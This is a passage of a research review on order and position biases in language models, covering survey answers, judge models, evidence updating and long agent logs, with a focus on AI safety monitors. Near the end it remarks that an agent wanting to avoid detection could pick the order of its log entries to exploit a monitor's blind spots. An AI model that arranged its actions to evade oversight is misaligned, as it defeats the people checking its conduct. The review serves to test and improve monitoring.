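Llama did better with the passage first in every language, while Qwen did slightly better with it last in every language except Vietnamese. Menschikov and colleagues conclude that the model matters more than the language. Llama's results are convincing evidence of this for the direction of the bias, but most of Qwen's differences are small enough to be due to chance. The size of Llama's bias varied fourfold between languages, though this may be partly because the questions came from different data sets.

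The language of the questions can greatly affect position bias in newer models too. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the correct answer to multiple-choice questions in each of four positions and compared models' accuracy. When GPT-5.2 was prompted to think step by step, its accuracy differed between the best and worst positions by 3.6 percentage points in English and 20.8 in Chinese. DeepSeek-V4's largest difference in any of the five languages tested was 3.4 points.

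Li and colleagues also found that larger models were usually less biased. When the models had to find an answer in one of 20 documents, moving that document changed GPT-5.2's accuracy by at most 2.7 points in any language, and the smallest model's by up to 9.8 points. Letting a model reason at length before answering reduced the differences further. These models are still transformers with causal masks, so the mask doesn't prevent nearly equal accuracy across positions.

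That result may not extend to difficult verdicts. The questions had clear right answers, and position should have little influence when a model can identify the right answer. A monitor deciding whether an ambiguous act broke a rule faces something closer to a choice between nearly equal options, for which Yin and colleagues found strong position effects.

The prompt also affects how much a model depends on order, even when the architecture and training stay the same. Adding five worked examples increased the gap between DeepSeek-V3.2's best and worst answer positions from 1.6 to 10.1 points in English. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 4 consistently showed primacy, but that the strength of the effect ranged from 0.17 to 0.88 nats across versions of the test.

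Architecture determines which tokens can draw on which others and gives an untrained network a tendency to favor the beginning and end of its input. It doesn't determine which end a trained model will favor or how much accuracy the model will lose on information elsewhere in the input. A developer therefore can't tell from a monitor's design which part of a log it is likely to neglect. Testing the model in English with one prompt also may not show how it behaves in Chinese or with another prompt.

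## Swap tests on models that answer questionnaires and grade answers

A developer who can't predict a model's order effects from its design can measure them with swap tests. Researchers have run these tests mostly on survey questions and on the grading of other models' answers. Both tasks resemble parts of an overseer's work, such as picking a verdict from a list or scoring a transcript against written criteria.

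### What to compare a swap with

A model's answers can vary from run to run, so an answer that changes after a swap may not have changed because of the order. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) measures this variation separately. Google's Gemini answered a media survey in the roles of many different people, with the whole questionnaire in one prompt. When the researchers ran the questionnaire twice in the same order, up to 14 percent of the simulated people changed their answer to a given question. When they shuffled the questions, up to 32 percent did. The two maximums may come from different questions, so the 18-point gap between them isn't necessarily the effect of order on any single question.

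Shuffling also raised average answers on the five-point scales by 0.05 to 0.30 points, but it didn't reverse any of the panel's main errors. For example, the simulated people still overstated their use of generative AI.

Researchers also have to separate an option's position from its label. In most multiple-choice prompts, option A comes first. If a researcher reorders the options but keeps the letters in alphabetical order, a model that favors the letter A looks the same as one that favors the first position. To tell them apart, the researcher has to move the letters too, so that A sometimes labels the option in third place. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, describes a continuing dispute over which of the two biases is stronger.

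Tests of question order need the same care. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) uses pairs of survey questions, such as whether the respondent favors affirmative action for racial minorities and for women. The researchers ran each pair with "favor" as option A and again with "favor" as option B. They also replaced the names in some well-known questions, asking about the honesty of Tony Blair and Gordon Brown instead of two American politicians. The new names make it harder for a model to reproduce a published result that was in its training data.

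### Models as survey respondents

Early studies tested whether models share people's response biases. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) took questions from a US opinion survey and altered them in five ways known to shift people's answers. One alteration reversed the order of the answer options in 271 questions. Nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 families, now several generations old, answered each version 50 times.

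The researchers also added typos and scrambled letters, which people can usually read past. No model matched the human pattern on all five alterations, and every model's answers shifted significantly in response to some of the misspellings. This makes any swap test harder to interpret, because if a misspelled word can change a model's answers, reversing the options might change them for reasons that have little to do with position.

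Tjuatja and colleagues also found that in seven of the nine models, uncertain answers were no more likely to shift than confident ones. This is weaker evidence that the models differ from people, because the survey experiment Krosnick worked on found no link between uncertainty and shifting in people either.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau uses to collect facts such as people's sex, income and health coverage. Instead of sampling answers, they recorded the probability that each model assigned to each answer letter. They then averaged the probability of "A" over different orders of the options and subtracted the share that an unbiased model would give it:

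A-bias = average probability of "A" − 1 / number of options

A model that always answers "A" to a two-option question scores 0.5. All the models had a substantial bias toward A, and the smaller ones chose it almost regardless of the question. The bias remained when the researchers moved the letter A to other positions, so the models favored the letter itself.

Averaging each answer's probability over the different orders removes this bias, but models without instruction training then divided their probability almost evenly among the options. The split in real answers varies much more from question to question. The population is split about evenly by sex, but most people answer no when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. An average over many orders can therefore be free of order effects and still contain almost no information.

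*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) found a large order effect in Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. The model answered each of a set of World Values Survey questions 500 times, with the answer scale reversed in about half the runs. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1 on which each answer had the same value in both orders. Reversing the answer scale moved the average answer by about 0.20 toward options that came later in the list.

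On a five-point scale, 0.20 is four fifths of a step. On a yes-or-no question it would be 20 percentage points, about nine times the average recency effect in Gallup's telephone experiments, although the questions were different.

Williams and colleagues told some versions of the model to answer as a member of a group, such as Germans or women, and trained others further on Reddit posts from these groups. All the versions favored later options, so the researchers attribute the bias to the underlying model. But the further training seems to have affected the strength of the bias, which ranged from 0.13 to 0.30 in the trained versions and only from 0.17 to 0.23 in the prompted ones.

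Models show order effects on questionnaires, but not always the ones people show. People reading a written list tend to favor early options, whereas Phi-3-mini, which was also given its list as text, favored late ones. *GYROval* points out that the human rule about reading and listening doesn't transfer directly to a model that processes text.

Reversing the order of the answers doesn't always change a study's conclusions. In *Stance Drift* (2026), an experiment on how AI alters people's messages, listing the answers from "disagree strongly" to "agree strongly" instead of the reverse visibly changed the detailed results, but one of the summary scores only went from 0.570 to 0.584.

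### Three measurements for a judge model

A judge model that compares two answers should at least prefer the same one in both orders. Shi and colleagues call the share of comparisons in which it does so position consistency. They also report repetition stability, which compares the judge's choices across identical runs, and preference fairness, a score from −1 to +1 that shows which position the judge favors when its choice changes with the order.

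The formula for preference fairness starts from *p*, the number of comparisons that flip toward the first position, and *r*, the number that flip toward the second:

raw score = r × r/(r + p) − p × p/(r + p)

The researchers then rescale the result to run from −1 to +1. Their formula combines two older measures, but it simplifies to *r* − *p*, so preference fairness is the share of comparisons that flip toward the second position minus the share that flip toward the first. If a judge is consistent in 80 of 100 comparisons, flips toward the second position in 15 and flips toward the first in 5, its position consistency is 0.80 and its preference fairness is +0.10.

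Shi and colleagues collected over 150,000 judgments from 15 judges. They used two sets of questions: MTBench, which covers general tasks such as writing and math, and DevBench, which covers software development. These are the results for five of the judges, all of them now old:

| Judge | MTBench consistency | MTBench fairness | DevBench consistency | DevBench fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.82 | +0.02 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
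| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.82 | +0.01 | 0.76 | +0.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.89 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.62 | +0.23 | 0.84 | +0.03 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.57 | +0.18 | 0.23 | +0.75 |

On DevBench, Claude 3 Haiku changed its choice in 77 percent of comparisons, nearly always in favor of the second answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost no net preference on MTBench but clearly favored the second answer on DevBench. A developer who measures a judge's bias on one task therefore can't assume it will be the same on another. The rules also differed between the two sets, since judges could declare a tie on DevBench but not on MTBench.

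Repetition stability gives an estimate of how many flips chance alone would produce. GPT-4 scored 0.97 on MTBench. A query scores 1 if its three runs agree and 2/3 if one differs, so the runs disagreed on about 9 percent of queries. If a judge picks one answer with probability *p* and the other with probability *q*, three runs disagree with probability 3*pq* and two runs with probability 2*pq*. A judge as variable as GPT-4 but with no position bias would therefore flip in about 6 percent of swaps, whereas GPT-4 flipped in 18 percent.

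Claude 3 Haiku's stability on the same questions was 0.89, so chance alone would produce flips in about 22 percent of swaps, but Haiku flipped in 43 percent. Both judges were biased by position, but running each order only once would exaggerate the bias more for Haiku.

Four of the judges were also asked to choose the best of three answers. Each list appeared in three orders, so that each answer held each position once, and a judge counted as consistent on a list only if it picked the same answer all three times. With three answers, consistency fell from 0.82 to 0.67 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0.70 to 0.34 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

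Some of this decline is due to the stricter test. A judge with no position bias that picks its favorite 90 percent of the time will name the same winner about 82 percent of the time in two runs, but only about 73 percent of the time in three. GPT-3.5 Turbo's decline is too large for this to be the main explanation. The preference fairness score is less informative for lists because it counts the second and third positions together as recency, so it can't reveal a preference for the middle.

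### Close pairs produce more flips

Shi and colleagues found that judges were more consistent when the two answers differed more in quality. This is plausible, but their method partly guarantees it. They calculated the quality gap from the judges' decisions, as the distance between an answer's win rate and 50 percent. Each inconsistent comparison counted as half a win. If a judge changes its choice every time the answers are swapped, every answer has a win rate of exactly 50 percent and the measured gap is zero, however different the answers are. Measuring the gap with human quality ratings would provide a cleaner test.

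A simple calculation still gives reason to expect the relationship. Suppose that coming first adds 0.2 points to a judge's opinion of an answer. Order then changes the winner only if the two answers are less than 0.2 points apart. If the gaps between answers are spread evenly from 0 to 0.4 points, half of the comparisons will flip. With the same bias, only 5 percent will flip if the gaps are spread evenly from 0 to 4 points.

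Lech Mazur, who runs several public tests of language models, built a benchmark from pairs of nearly identical stories. To create each pair, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each made the same small change to the same short story. Mazur had 27 judges compare 193 pairs in both orders. In April 2026, posting as @LechMazur (2026), he reported that the median judge changed its choice when the order was reversed in 45 percent of the pairs for which it named a winner both times (44.8 percent in his repository). On average, the judges picked the first story they saw 63.3 percent of the time.

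The flip rate alone doesn't prove position bias. The repository holds 10,422 answers (27 judges × 193 pairs × 2 orders), so each judge saw each prompt only once. A judge that chose at random would flip in half the pairs, more often than the median judge did.

The rate at which judges picked the first story is better evidence. A judge that prefers the same story in both orders picks the first one shown once in two tries. A judge that flips toward the first position picks it both times, and one that flips toward the second never does. A rate of 63.3 percent therefore means that flips toward the first position outnumber flips toward the second by about 27 percent of all pairs with a winner in both orders. Random choice would not produce that imbalance, and it couldn't explain GPT-5.4's flip rate of 66.3 percent, the highest in the test.

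GPT-5.4 ran at its high reasoning setting. Reasoning at length reduced position bias in the multilingual tests by Li and colleagues, where the questions had clear right answers, but it evidently doesn't guarantee consistency on close pairs.

A few judges departed from the general pattern. *Ingest* (2026), a set of notes on the repository, reports that Mistral Large 3 favored the second story, while ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 usually named a winner and seldom flipped. Xiaomi's MiMo had a flip rate of only 19.8 percent, but it named a winner in both orders for 54.9 percent of the pairs. A low flip rate can therefore result from frequent ties.

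According to the notes, the 44.8 percent figure also should not be applied to other kinds of comparison, because tiny differences in wording may decide the choice when two stories are almost the same. The benchmark also did not measure how often people would flip on these pairs. The test dates from April, so it has no results for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

Flips between nearly identical stories do little harm, but flips on borderline transcripts can matter more, because an overseer may still have to decide whether to alert someone.

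### Good options, poor options and the middle one

Yin and colleagues found that models favored the first of two good options but the second of two poor ones, both for wall colors and for job applicants' resumes. The switch came at a different quality level for each of the three models. Of the four quality levels for colors, Llama 3 8B favored the first option in the top three, GPT-4o-mini in the top two, and Claude 3 Haiku only in the highest.

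One explanation the researchers suggest is that a model compares each option with a typical one from its training data, then exaggerates the first option's merits if it is good or its faults if it is poor. They acknowledge that this doesn't explain why some models favor the middle of three options. If overseers behave similarly, one that favors the first of two good transcripts might tend to pick the second when it has to choose the less harmful of two bad ones.

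Position influenced hiring choices much more than gender did. GPT-4o-mini chose the applicant in its favored position 93.6 percent of the time when both applicants had the same gender, and 92.8 percent of the time when one was a man and the other a woman. It slightly preferred women, choosing them in 54.8 percent of the mixed-gender comparisons.

With three options, GPT-4o-mini favored the middle resume at three of the four quality levels. Among the worst colors, Claude 3 Haiku chose the middle one 83 percent of the time. Among the second-best colors, Llama 3 8B never chose the middle one and split its choices evenly between the first and last. A swap test with only two options can't detect a preference for or against the middle.

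As with the colors, order could hide a real preference between two resumes. For one pair, the model was 1.5 times as likely to choose one resume as the other in repeated runs at a higher temperature.

These experiments don't show how often position decides a choice in general, because for each quality level the researchers deliberately picked a pair of colors for which the model had no consistent preference across orders. As expected with such pairs, position decided nearly every choice at temperature zero. The selection doesn't undermine the later finding that a real preference lay behind many of those choices.

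### The order of a rubric

A judge that scores one answer at a time has no second answer to swap, but developers often give it a rubric that lists what each score means. The judge then picks the description that fits the answer best. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a multiple-choice question and tests whether the order of the descriptions affects the score.

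For a five-point rubric, the test used ten orders: five rotations of the usual list (1-2-3-4-5, then 2-3-4-5-1, and so on) and five rotations of the reversed list. Each score appeared twice in each position, so a judge that gave an answer the same score every time would pick each position 20 percent of the time.

Six models with downloadable weights scored chatbot answers, stories and news summaries. On the summaries, Google's Gemma 3 27B picked the last position 31.4 percent of the time and the first 11.5 percent. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B picked the first position 27.8 percent of the time and the last 16.8 percent. The larger GPT-OSS-120B picked each close to 20 percent of the time. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the model, even when the prompt is the same.

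The bias was usually weakest with three or five score levels and stronger with two or nine. With two levels, Gemma 3 27B scored 0.172 on the researchers' measure of bias, which corresponds to a split of about 59 to 41 between the two positions. Replacing a monitor's rating scale with pass or fail may therefore not remove position bias, and could increase it.

With many rubrics, the judge scores several criteria at once, such as the coherence, relevance and fluency of a summary. Xu and colleagues found that the order of these criteria also had a statistically significant effect on scores in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. In the most extreme case, a criterion's average score differed by 0.80 points on a five-point scale between its best and worst positions.

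The effect might come from the scores a judge has already written rather than from a criterion's position in the list. A researcher could test this by asking for each score in a separate prompt that still includes the full list of criteria.

Such shifts can change which answer ranks first. Xu and colleagues ranked four answers to each question by their average score over the ten rubric orders, then by their average over ten runs in the usual order. The top answer differed for 15 to 41 percent of the questions, depending on the judge and the data. This probably overstates the effect of bias, because repeated runs in one order at temperature zero give nearly the same whole-number score, so answers often tie for first place. Averaging over different orders produces fractions that break those ties.

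The repeated runs also served as a control. Averaging over the ten orders brought the judges' scores closer to human ratings, but ten runs in the usual order produced only 8 percent of that improvement. Most of the gain therefore came from varying the order rather than from repetition.

Telling the judges to ignore the order of the options had almost no effect on the bias, and asking them to check each option step by step reduced it by only 8 percent. More reasoning had mixed results. When GPT-OSS-20B scored stories, the bias fell sharply from low to medium reasoning effort, then rose slightly at high effort.

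An overseer that sorts transcripts into "acceptable", "unacceptable" and "unclear" also chooses from a list. The Collective Intelligence Project's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* reports that models changed their classification of ambiguous items nearly every time the prompt template or the order of the categories changed. The result combines the two changes, so it doesn't show how much the order of the categories contributed.

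## Experiments on models that update on a sequence of evidence

Several research teams have tested whether the order of evidence changes a model's conclusion, by giving models biological findings, conflicting reports, points on a curve or lists of character traits in different orders. These experiments are a more direct test of whether a monitor would draw the same conclusion from a case file in any order than swap tests on judge models, which involve picking the better of two answers.

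### One finding in four places

Igoe and colleagues gave models the results of related experiments from published data, then asked for the probability that a biological hypothesis is true, for example that a drug makes a certain gene more active in one line of cancer cells. To test for order effects, the researchers put one result that strongly supported the hypothesis first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a list of ten. The other nine results were neutral and stayed in the same order, so the model should have stated the same probability each time. The researchers measured bias as the probability the model stated when the supporting result came first minus the average probability it stated when that result came in the three later positions.

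They tested two frontier models, the open-weight model Qwen3, and three versions of Qwen3 that they had trained on the task and named Ibis0. One version states a probability immediately and another reasons first. The third, the classifier, writes nothing and converts the model's final internal state into a single number. These are the averages over 256 cases in each of three fields of biology:

| Model | Bias toward first place (decibans) | 95% interval | Belief with the finding first, if it is 50% with the finding later |
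|---|---|---|---|
| Ibis0 classifier | +1.01 | +0.82 to +1.22 | 55.8% |
| Qwen3, no reasoning | +0.69 | +0.21 to +1.18 | 54.0% |
| Qwen3, reasoning | +0.20 | +0.11 to +0.30 | 51.2% |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | +0.18 | +0.10 to +0.26 | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.03 | −0.29 to +0.23 | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | −0.37 to −0.18 | 48.4% |
| Ibis0, reasoning | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.21 | 48.4% |

One deciban multiplies the odds by about 1.26, moving a belief from 50 percent to about 56 percent. This could matter for a monitor that flags anything above 50 percent. If it would assign a probability of 44 to 50 percent with the decisive entry late in the file, putting that entry first would push it over the threshold.

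Reasoning before answering lowered the measure by about half a deciban in both the original Qwen3 and the trained model. The trained model went from +0.18 to −0.27, so reasoning replaced a lean toward the first place with a slightly larger lean toward later places. The estimated reduction for the original Qwen3 is imprecise, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.96 decibans.

The trained model that answers immediately gave the finding about as much weight when it came tenth as when it came first, and less when it came in between. A researcher who compared only those two positions would have missed this bias.

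### The best forecaster had the largest bias

The classifier made the best forecasts of all the models tested but had the largest primacy effect. Igoe and colleagues measured forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the hypothesis was true, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. The classifier scored 0.177, while always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. GPT-5.6 Sol had no detectable position bias, but its forecasts were not significantly better than always answering 50 percent.

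An order effect of this size barely changes an accuracy score. If the correct probability is 50 percent, answering 56 percent raises the expected Brier score by less than 0.004. The score also covers only the order the model saw, so it doesn't penalize a model for answering differently when the same evidence comes in another order. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) makes the general point that a model can violate exchangeability and still predict almost as well as exact Bayesian updating on the sequence it was given.

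This doesn't explain why the classifier was more biased than the other two trained versions, since their training also rewarded accurate probabilities. One difference is that the classifier writes no text, and neither do the activation probes in OpenAI's monitoring system. The probes are far smaller than the classifier and may not share its bias, but a developer could run the same four-position test on them.

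Part of the classifier's position bias also comes from overreacting to evidence in general. Its changes of belief were about 2.4 times as large as the outcomes justified. Shrinking them all to the right size would reduce the bias to about 0.4 decibans.

Igoe and colleagues also tested whether models add evidence correctly. They paired a result supporting a hypothesis with a mirror-image result that counted equally against it, then compared the pair's effect with the sum of the two separate effects. They averaged over both presentation orders to cancel order effects. Qwen3 with reasoning had a position bias of only 0.20 decibans, but its response to a pair differed from the sum by 2.87 decibans, a kind of error that a swap test would miss. The discrepancy was 4.16 decibans for the classifier and 0.26 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

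### Reading order against event time

The biological findings had no dates, so the position test couldn't compare the effect of reading order with that of event order. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, compared the two using fictional scenarios in which two sources disagree about a fact, such as where an item is or whether someone has permission. They separately varied which report came first in the text and whether the event behind one of the answers happened at 08:00 or 12:00.

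The table shows how many percentage points each change shifted the models' choices in the 300 most closely matched scenarios. For reading order, a positive figure means primacy and a negative figure means recency. For event time, a positive figure means the model chose an answer more often when its event happened later.

| Model | Reading order | Event time |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −43.7 | +52.3 |
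| Qwen3.6-27B | −28.1 | +69.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −8.2 | +44.2 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | +39.4 | +17.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −13.8 | +68.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −2.3 | +25.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −0.2 | +99.8 |

GPT-6 Sol behaved almost exactly as an overseer should when newer information replaces older information. It relied on when each event happened and ignored where the report appeared in the sequence. Qwen3.5-27B also used event times, but reading order affected its choices nearly as much. The figure for InternVL3.5-14B is less certain because about 12 percent of its answers were unusable.

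Some of these averages understate the effect in particular cases. Reading order moved GPT-5.4's choices by 26 points when the event behind the answer was late, but by only 1.7 points when it was early.

A small reading-order effect also doesn't guarantee good judgment. One source had seven of its last eight reports proved right, and the other had four. Qwen3.8-27B could identify the source with the better record 99.5 percent of the time, but swapping the two records didn't change any of its choices.

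Zhang and colleagues then added text to the prompts for all 500 of their scenarios. Restating the relevant facts in plain prose cut the reading-order effect from 41.8 to 6.6 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 26.7 to 3.3 in Qwen3.6-27B. But irrelevant text of similar length cut it to 16.0 and 11.7 points, which is most of the improvement. Any added text probably weakens recency by separating the last report from the question. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B, which favored the first report, became more dependent on order with every kind of added text, as this explanation would predict.

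When the researchers added a trusted record that settled the disputed fact, InternVL answered correctly 96.3 percent of the time, and every other model in the table did so at least 96.8 percent of the time. The large order effects occur when the evidence leaves real doubt.

### Two documents that disagree

Results from other experiments with two conflicting sources differ on whether models favor the source at the start or the end of the prompt. Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, gave seven small open-weight models a series of risk measurements and a written summary that pointed the opposite way, then asked whether the next value would be high or low. Nearly all the models were more accurate when the correct source came last, a recency effect that was stronger for text than for numbers. The Qwen3 models relied on the numbers regardless of their position,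 and in several conditions the larger ones did worse than chance when the text was right.

The Gemma 4 experiment in *Words Speak Louder Than Order* found primacy instead. The small model Gemma 4-e4b read two short documents recommending different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall" for a way of running projects, and had to choose one. The model might simply find one word more likely than the other, and swapping the documents would not correct for this, so the experiment used four versions of each prompt, covering both orders of the documents and both assignments of the words to them. Averaging over the four cancels any preference for a word. In a pilot without this precaution, word preferences created a false effect of 1.58 nats, several times the size of some of the real effects.

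The strength of the primacy effect depended on the wording. If the choice were otherwise even, the model would choose the first document's word between 54 and 71 percent of the time, depending on the wording used. The effect was strongest when the documents had neutral labels and were identical except for the recommended word. Rewording one document weakened the effect, as did labeling one an official guideline and the other a team update without rewording either.

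Those labels could also matter more than position. In the version with the clearest contrast, the difference between "official guideline" and "team update" had about four times as much influence as the difference between first and second place, and the model favored the update. The experiment used only 13 pairs of words and one model, so the ratio may not hold elsewhere.

The effect of order can also depend on a model's prior beliefs. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) tested models with equal amounts of evidence for and against a prior belief. The models kept the belief more often when the supporting evidence came first. Written reasoning changed their answers little and often seemed to justify the view they had already formed. This is less encouraging than the half-deciban reduction in the biology test.

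### Asch's trait lists on three chatbots

Hämäläinen (2025), in *On Psychology of AI*, adapted Asch's experiment on how people form impressions of others to test three older models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet). He made 200 pairs of job candidates. The candidates in each pair had the same six traits, but one list began with the three good traits and the other with the three bad ones. He first showed the models both candidates together and asked which to interview, then had them rate each candidate separately from 1 to 5.

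| Model | Task | Preferred good traits first | Preferred bad traits first | No preference or refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Choice | 65.5% | 31% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | Ratings | 9.5% | 23% | 67.5% |
| Gemini | Choice | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5% |
| Gemini | Ratings | 1.5% | 59% | 39.5% |
| Claude | Choice | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude | Ratings | 5% | 17.5% | 77.5% |

GPT-4o showed primacy, like Asch's students, when it had to choose between candidates. When it rated them one at a time, it showed recency, giving higher marks to those whose good traits came last. Claude always refused to choose because the candidates had the same traits. But when it rated them separately, it too gave some of them different marks, usually favoring the one whose good traits came last.

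Claude's refusals show how a swap test can miss a bias if the model sees both orders in one prompt. The model can then recognize that the material is the same and answer consistently. It can't make that comparison when it reads a single real file.

### Asking during the evidence or after it

People who judge a short series of evidence item by item tend to show recency effects, while those who judge once at the end show primacy effects in some experiments and no order effect in others. In *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths (2026) tested whether the timing of the question also changes order effects in language models. They found that many models diverge from the human pattern and that newer models have stronger position biases than their predecessors.

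Only the abstract of this work is publicly available. It doesn't include effect sizes, the names of the models, a description of the evidence, or which bias goes with which timing of judgment. If the models reverse the usual prediction for people, a monitor that scores a transcript segment by segment would overweight the early segments, and one that judges only at the end would overweight the late ones. A developer who chose a single final verdict because it reduces recency bias in people might then increase that bias in a model.

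The finding about newer models conflicts with some other evidence. Zhang and colleagues measured a reading-order effect of 43.7 points in Qwen3.5-27B but only 8.2 points in Qwen3.8-27B. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models changed their beliefs more consistently with Bayes' rule, though it covered only models trained solely to predict text. Both results could be compatible with the abstract if newer models are worse mainly when they have to answer partway through. Checking this would require testing the same models both when they answer partway through and when they answer only at the end.

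A language model retains nothing between separate prompts, so a question partway through can affect its final verdict only if the earlier answer stays in the context. The verdict may then shift toward that answer or away from it. *Ask WhAI* (2025) describes something like the first effect in a simulated medical case, where a model that had to give a diagnosis and then justify its belief in it seemed to keep the two consistent. Its belief scores also depended on the order in which it had consulted a psychiatrist, a neurologist and a rheumatologist.

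The order of the questions can change a model's answers even when the evidence stays fixed. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), GPT-4o and a Claude model estimated how likely a piece of evidence was under each hypothesis, either before or after giving a probability for the hypothesis. The order substantially changed the probabilities they gave. A developer who asks a monitor for likelihood ratios to make its reasoning more careful may therefore also change its conclusion.

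Models that act after each new piece of information can depend heavily on the latest piece. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), GPT and Gemini models chose repeatedly between options and saw the payoffs each time. In one task, two rounds after the better option had paid more, they chose it only 50 to 55 percent of the time, almost as if the earlier rounds had no influence. People in the same experiment took more of the earlier rounds into account.

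Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, compared models such as GPT-4o with a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method that predicts a curve and calculates how uncertain each prediction is. By design, its results don't depend on the order of the data. The models saw a growing set of points on an unknown curve and predicted its height elsewhere, without written reasoning. The researchers revealed the same points with the most informative first, the least informative first, or in random order, and gave the Gaussian process the same sequences.

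The Gaussian process ended in the same state regardless of the order of the points, while the language models' final predictions and confidence could vary with the order. The language models' confidence also fell and then recovered as points accumulated, reaching its minimum earlier when the informative points came first. A point that contradicted the others did more lasting damage when it came late. The order effects came from the language models rather than the task, since the Gaussian process used the same points without showing any.

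### Probabilities, choices and token probabilities

These effects are hard to compare in size because the researchers measured different things. Igoe and colleagues used stated probabilities, which they could convert into decibans and compare with Bayes' rule. But models output only a limited set of values. If a model answers in steps of five percentage points, its answer can't move from 50 percent by less than 0.9 decibans in any one case, so the small biases in the table showed up only in the average over 768 cases.

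Choices are closer to a monitor's decision to flag or pass a record, but the share that changes depends on how evenly balanced the evidence is. The 43.7-point effect in Qwen3.5-27B comes from conflicts that the researchers deliberately left unresolved, so it doesn't predict how often the model would change its verdict on ordinary files.

Token probabilities show how strongly a model favors each answer, so a researcher can detect a shift even when the answer stays the same. The Gemma 4 experiment could therefore detect small effects with only 784 runs of the model. Lei and Cooper instead used token probabilities to measure a model's confidence in the digits it wrote, which may differ from the confidence it would state. The method suits models that answer immediately. If a model reasons first, its last token mostly reflects the conclusion it has already reached, and the researcher has to repeat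 the whole process many times to measure how strongly it favors each answer.

GPT-4o's results on the trait lists show that the type of measurement can change the apparent direction of a bias. Ratings can also hide preferences too small to change a score by a whole point. GPT-4o gave both candidates the same score in two thirds of the pairs, and some of those ties may conceal such preferences.

### What carries over to safety verdicts

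Current frontier models can be almost free of order effects when they reason over a short set of clearly separated items. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol both showed order effects close to zero, in different tests. Reasoning also helps when the strength of the evidence is known. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, told models how often each invented type of protein produces each test result. Models generally violated Bayes' rule without reasoning, but modern reasoning models calculated the probabilities exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten results.

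A monitor could do the same calculation if it knew, for instance, how often a security scanner raises false alarms. But most entries in an agent's log come without such figures, so the monitor has to estimate how much more likely a vague message would be from an agent that had broken a rule than from one that hadn't. That estimate can depend on what the monitor has just read.

In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), models decided on a request after seeing earlier cases. The recorded outcomes of those cases moved the decision toward the same outcome, while their facts moved it the opposite way, by contrast. A monitor that reads about a serious case that was rejected could therefore become more lenient because the case was serious and stricter because it was rejected. The paper also cites an experiment by Temkit in which the positive or negative slant of earlier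 conversation turns shifted 12 models' judgments of the same item, mostly when the models were uncertain about it.

The tests of evidence order leave out much of what an overseer does. The longest list in the position test had ten items, and nobody knows whether the one-deciban bias would grow, shrink or change direction over thousands of log entries. The models judged biology, documents and job candidates, but not whether an agent had exceeded its authority. In that task, safety training might make them more alert to certain acts, wherever those acts appear in the sequence. The researchers also chose the order of the evidence, whereas an agent that wanted to avoid detection could choose its own order and learn from experience which worked best.

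A developer could adapt the four-position test to begin filling these gaps. Each case file would contain ten independent documents about one incident, with timestamps intact and one damning document placed first, fourth, seventh or tenth. The monitor would judge half the files after every document, with its earlier scores left in the context, and the other half only at the end. The developer would record both the monitor's stated probability and whether it flags the file, since the probability would reveal biases too small to change a verdict. Matching files without the damning document would show whether the false positive rate also depends on when the monitor judges.

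## Tests on long agent transcripts and logs

The position test on biological findings used ten short results about one hypothesis. An agent's log can contain thousands of routine entries and only one that determines the verdict. The monitor has to find that entry before weighing it, and a swap test on two answers or ten documents is a poor measure of how well the monitor searches.

Each routine step added to a log gives the monitor another chance to make a mistake, even though such steps should not change the verdict. If a monitor mistook one routine step in 10,000 for a harmful one, it would raise a false alarm on about 1 percent of harmless 100-step logs and 39 percent of harmless 5,000-step logs. Requiring stronger evidence to avoid those false alarms would also make it miss more harmful steps. Length can therefore lower the detection rate even when a monitor reads every part of the log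 equally well.

### Separating length from position

The number of steps before an event and the number after it determine both its position and the length of the log. A researcher can't lengthen a log without changing at least one of those numbers, so the choice of comparison matters. Here are four versions of a log with one harmful step:

| Version | Steps before the event | Steps after the event | Total steps |
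|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 50 | 50 | 101 |
| Padded at the start | 4,050 | 50 | 4,101 |
| Padded at the end | 50 | 4,050 | 4,101 |
| Padded equally at both ends | 2,050 | 2,050 | 4,101 |

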